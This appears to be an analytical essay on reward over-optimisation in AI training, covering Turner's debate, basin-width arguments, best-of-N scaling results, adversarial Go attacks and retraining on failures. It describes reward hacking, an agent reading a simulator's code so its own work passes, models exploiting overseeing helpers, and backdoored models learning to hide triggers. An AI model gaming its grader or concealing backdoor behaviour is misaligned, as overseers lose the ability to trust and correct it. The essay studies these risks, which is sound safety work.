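Turner's main evidence comes from people. The brain's reward circuits help to form our values, but we rarely organise our lives around activating them, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade plainly isn't trying to. Turner also describes an exception, a woman whose doctors placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and gave her a button to control the current. She found the stimulation so pleasant that she spent whole days pressing the button, and she neglected her family and hygiene for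 two years. Her reward circuits evidently had a region of very high score and very low true value. The case fits Turner's claim that ordinary life seldom leads to such regions, but it shows that a single new option can make one easy to reach.

### The replies to Turner

Critics replying to Turner's posts mostly agreed with Turner about agents that chase grades, but doubted that agents with direct goals avoid the problem. Suppose trainers want an agent to value diamonds but mistakenly reward a plan that produces only pictures of diamonds. The agent may come to value the pictures, and it can then pursue them competently without deceiving itself.

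Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small habits, and someone who loses one of them still likes sweets. The critic replied that the danger lies in habits the trainers reinforced by mistake rather than in missing ones. This seems right, because Turner's answer shows that good values can survive small losses, which helps little if training instilled the wrong values.

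Another participant defended Turner by arguing that an agent with a direct goal requires less of its developers, who only have to instil the goal. Developers of a grade-chasing agent need a grader that the agent can't exploit, and must also make the agent care about it. The critic objected that both designs depend on judging the system's plans accurately, since trainers who can't do this will reward the wrong plans while trying to instil the goal. The participant eventually agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising, but still preferred direct goals on balance.

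A further objection was that capable agents may turn values that began as loose habits into explicit targets. For example, a student who moves to an island full of distractions can adopt "work hard" as a target and plan towards it. An agent that does the same might maximise a target that is slightly wrong.

In these discussions, Turner acknowledged that trainers may need to assign rewards very carefully in every situation that arises, until the agent can steer its own training. This still requires much less than scoring every possible plan correctly. If training encounters 100,000 of the 10^9 plans, the trainers have to judge only those 100,000. But training also changes which plans the system proposes, so plans that L overrates become more common among the ones the trainers see.

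Turner's argument also covers only the goals of a trained agent, not the use of a grader during training. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring outputs, so they can lead to H even if a high score is not one of the model's goals.

### The wide-basin argument

The other reason for optimism is that gradient training seems to favour broad regions and simple solutions. One premise is that the chance of ending in a basin of attraction is proportional to its volume. If one basin is half as wide as another in each of 100 dimensions, its volume is 2^-100 (about 10^-30) times the other's.

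A second premise concerns the size of the training steps. Near the top of a smooth peak of height M, the score at a distance x from the top is roughly

M − λx²/2

where λ measures how sharply the peak curves. The slope there is −λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η moves the search from x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the top by more than the last one did, and the search leaves the peak. With η = 0.01, training cannot settle on a peak with λ above 200. A peak of that curvature that rises 1 point above its surroundings is only 0.1 wide on each side. Lowering the learning rate weakens this protection, and developers often do lower it during training.

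The remaining premise is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules. A rule with an exception for one strange input is more complicated than the same rule without the exception, so training should be less likely to produce it.

There is a related argument that gradient training rarely gets stuck at poor local optima. At a point where the slope is zero, the score may curve up or down in each direction. If a network had 10,000 parameters and each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance that they all curve down would be 2^-10000, so there would almost always be a way up. Critics pointed out that the directions are not independent, and that an algorithm that climbs until it can't go higher does not sample points at random. One critic had found many local optima in problems with about 10,000 parameters. To the extent that the argument is correct, it is a reason to doubt that training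 will miss the hazard, because a search that seldom gets stuck is more likely to reach the highest scores, even if they lie in the hazardous region.

### Narrow among outputs, wide among parameters

The wide-basin argument concerns width in the space the optimiser searches. When engineers train a network, that space consists of weight settings, whereas H consists of outputs. A tiny region of H can therefore correspond to a vast region of weight space.

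Consider a policy with a single parameter θ. It returns one particular catastrophic plan, which L scores as 1, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and otherwise returns a safe plan with a score of 0. At θ = −13.8 the catastrophic plan has a probability of one in a million. At every value of θ above 5 its probability exceeds 99%. A single plan out of a billion therefore corresponds to an endless plateau of nearly perfect average scores. The limit on step size does not exclude it, because a plateau is almost flat.

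Reaching the plateau is harder. At θ = −13.8 the slope of the average score is only about one in a million, and a training run that samples 1,000 plans has a 99.9% chance of never drawing the catastrophic one. If nothing connects ordinary outputs to the hazard, its rarity gives real protection.

Often a series of steadily higher-scoring answers connects typical answers to the rare region. Suppose answers can flatter the user to any degree from 0 to 6, each degree is ten times rarer than the one below it, and the learned objective L scores each degree higher than the last. About one answer in a million then has degree 6, so sampling a million answers from the original model gives roughly a 63% chance of finding one. Now suppose that each round of training makes the most flattering answers found so far typical, so that the next degree turns up about once in ten draws. Fifty draws then have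 a 99.5% chance of including the next degree, and six rounds would usually reach degree 6 after 300 draws in all. This works because the score rises at every step. If only degree 6 scored highly, training would not make the degrees in between more common.

A planner that understands its grader may not need intermediate steps to reach such a region. The electricity-grid agent could read the simulator's code and work out which change would let its own software pass. The width of the region would hardly matter, because the agent would find the region by reasoning instead of trying changes at random.

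*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about helpers, the models that developers use to train or oversee a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal, and the likelihood also depends on the main system's ability, including its computing power. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the main system for signs of an acquired goal. Engineers can therefore protect some helpers by keeping them out of training. They lose part of that protection if they keep retraining until the main system passes inspection, because this also selects for systems that the inspection passes by mistake.

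### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which one reward model serves as U. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the version that Gao, Schulman and Hilton presented at a 2023 conference. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judgement, and a second reward model learned from its preferences. As optimisation against the learned model increased, the gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then stalled or fell.

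The square root has a simple origin. If true rewards are normally distributed, the best of N independent draws is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The usual figure for the KL divergence of best-of-N is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is close to ln N − 1 for large N, so the best possible gain grows roughly as √K.

In an invented example of the whole curve, the gain in true reward is 2√K − 0.4K. The next table shows how many draws best-of-N needs to reach each point.

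| KL divergence in nats | Draws N | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 147 | 2.4 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 24 million | 1.6 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

A tester who tried up to 8,192 draws would see a gain within 2% of the maximum and might conclude that over-optimisation was not a problem. Reinforcement learning can go much further along such a curve, because it changes the outputs' probabilities instead of waiting for each rare output to appear by chance.

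Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with newer systems. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the learned models on between 600 and 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons. They then used each learned model to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward it achieved at any number of answers.

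That peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly as √(log M), which grows by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that test hardly distinguishes them. The square root fit better for the larger models. Growth was still slow when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

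Their theory explains why data limits useful optimisation. It treats the true rewards of different answers as independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and supposes that a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data gives no information about the rest. The best an optimiser can do is to find the best of those 2pM answers, so the average gain is at most

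σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the limit set by the data is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget proportional to log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one gives up possible gains.

In this theory, an untested answer is on average as good as an unselected one, so an optimiser that goes too far beyond the data loses its gains but on average does no worse than the original model. This assumption about untested answers would be false if they included a hazard that L ranks highly. Engineers also couldn't choose N the way the experiment did, because it used the gold reward to find the peak.

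Larger reward models seem to help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier results in which larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one when both were trained directly on preferences. Policy size made little difference, though the experiment compared only two sizes. The paper also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited misspecified rewards, earning a higher learned reward and a lower true one than weaker agents. These results are compatible because a larger reward model can fit human preferences more closely, whereas a more capable agent cannot fix a reward that leaves something out.

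### Poor quality and catastrophe

A fall in gold reward shows that the selected answers became worse by the gold model's standard, for example longer or less relevant, but not that any of them would cause a disaster. Many of the flaws that optimisers exploit are also common before optimisation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, for example, optimisation produced more lists, which were never rare and did little harm.

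The same experiments could easily miss a rare catastrophe. Aouad and colleagues sampled about 1.05 million answers across all 128 prompts, so a type of answer with a probability of one in a million had only a 65% chance of appearing at all. If it did appear, L ranked it first, and its true reward was ten standard deviations below average, the average true reward over the 128 prompts would fall by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A smooth curve of average quality is therefore weak evidence about H in either direction.

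A deliberate search can find outputs that sampling misses, such as the improbable token sequences that Kwa and colleagues constructed. But a penalised training run may do little to favour them.

### Go programs that lose to strange opponents

Failures are clearer in Go, because the result of a game doesn't depend on a judgement of quality. Researchers took a Go program that plays far better than any person, froze it so that it could no longer learn, and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won reliably, even though the program had learned largely by playing against copies of itself, which should make a program robust to opponents. Opponents trained the same way also defeated simulated robots that had learned by reinforcement learning.

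The program's estimate of its position corresponds to L, and the hazardous region is the set of positions it badly misjudges. Self-play can leave these errors uncorrected because a copy of the program misjudges the same positions and seldom plays towards them. Such positions are rare in the program's normal games, but an opponent that trains against the frozen program can reach them routinely. Reaching them took a whole training run against that one program, so a handful of test games against ordinary opponents would not have revealed the problem.

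Training the program against the attacks was not an effective defence. Training it against a varied population of opponents worked better, because attackers then needed more computing power, but it didn't prevent the attack. Programs that searched further ahead before each move were also harder to exploit.

Not every optimiser behaves like these attackers, which researchers built to find weaknesses that an ordinary opponent rarely would. But a language model that trains against a frozen reward model is in much the same position as the attacker, because it earns a reward for every answer that the reward model overrates. The partial defences are more useful in that setting because developers decide how long their own optimiser runs, whereas a Go program cannot limit its opponent's computing power.

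### Retraining on the failures

Developers can also search for outputs that a reward model overrates, have people label them, and retrain the reward model on those labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each further round helps less. Even if quality declines more slowly, the reward model may still give high scores to some hazardous outputs.

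Whether retraining removes a problem or moves it depends on how well the correction generalises. Suppose the 1,000 catastrophic plans among the 10^9 fall into ten groups of 100, and L scores all of them above the safe plans. The engineers draw three million plans and inspect the winner. If it is catastrophic, they correct the scores of its whole group. Then they search again with fresh draws. If correcting one group doesn't change the reward model's scores for the others, the risk changes as follows.

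| Groups corrected | Chance that the next search returns a catastrophic plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 9 | 26% |
| 10 | 0% |

The early corrections achieve almost nothing, because a plan from another group then ranks highest. After nine corrections, the next search has a 74% chance of finding no catastrophe, so engineers who stopped at the first clean result would probably leave the last group in place. If one group remains, ten clean searches in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. A single correction might fix all ten groups if they share a feature that the reward model can learn.

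The engineers can check which case they are in by correcting some groups and then running a new search that isn't limited to the old failures. This is the test that matters in Go, because a program that resists an earlier attacker can still lose to one trained against its latest version.

Retraining the main system on discovered failures can also hide harmful behaviour instead of removing it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work on backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that researchers train a model to show only when its input contains a trigger. The backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to hide its trigger. Such a model behaves well on the inputs that testers search but still behaves harmfully on some others.
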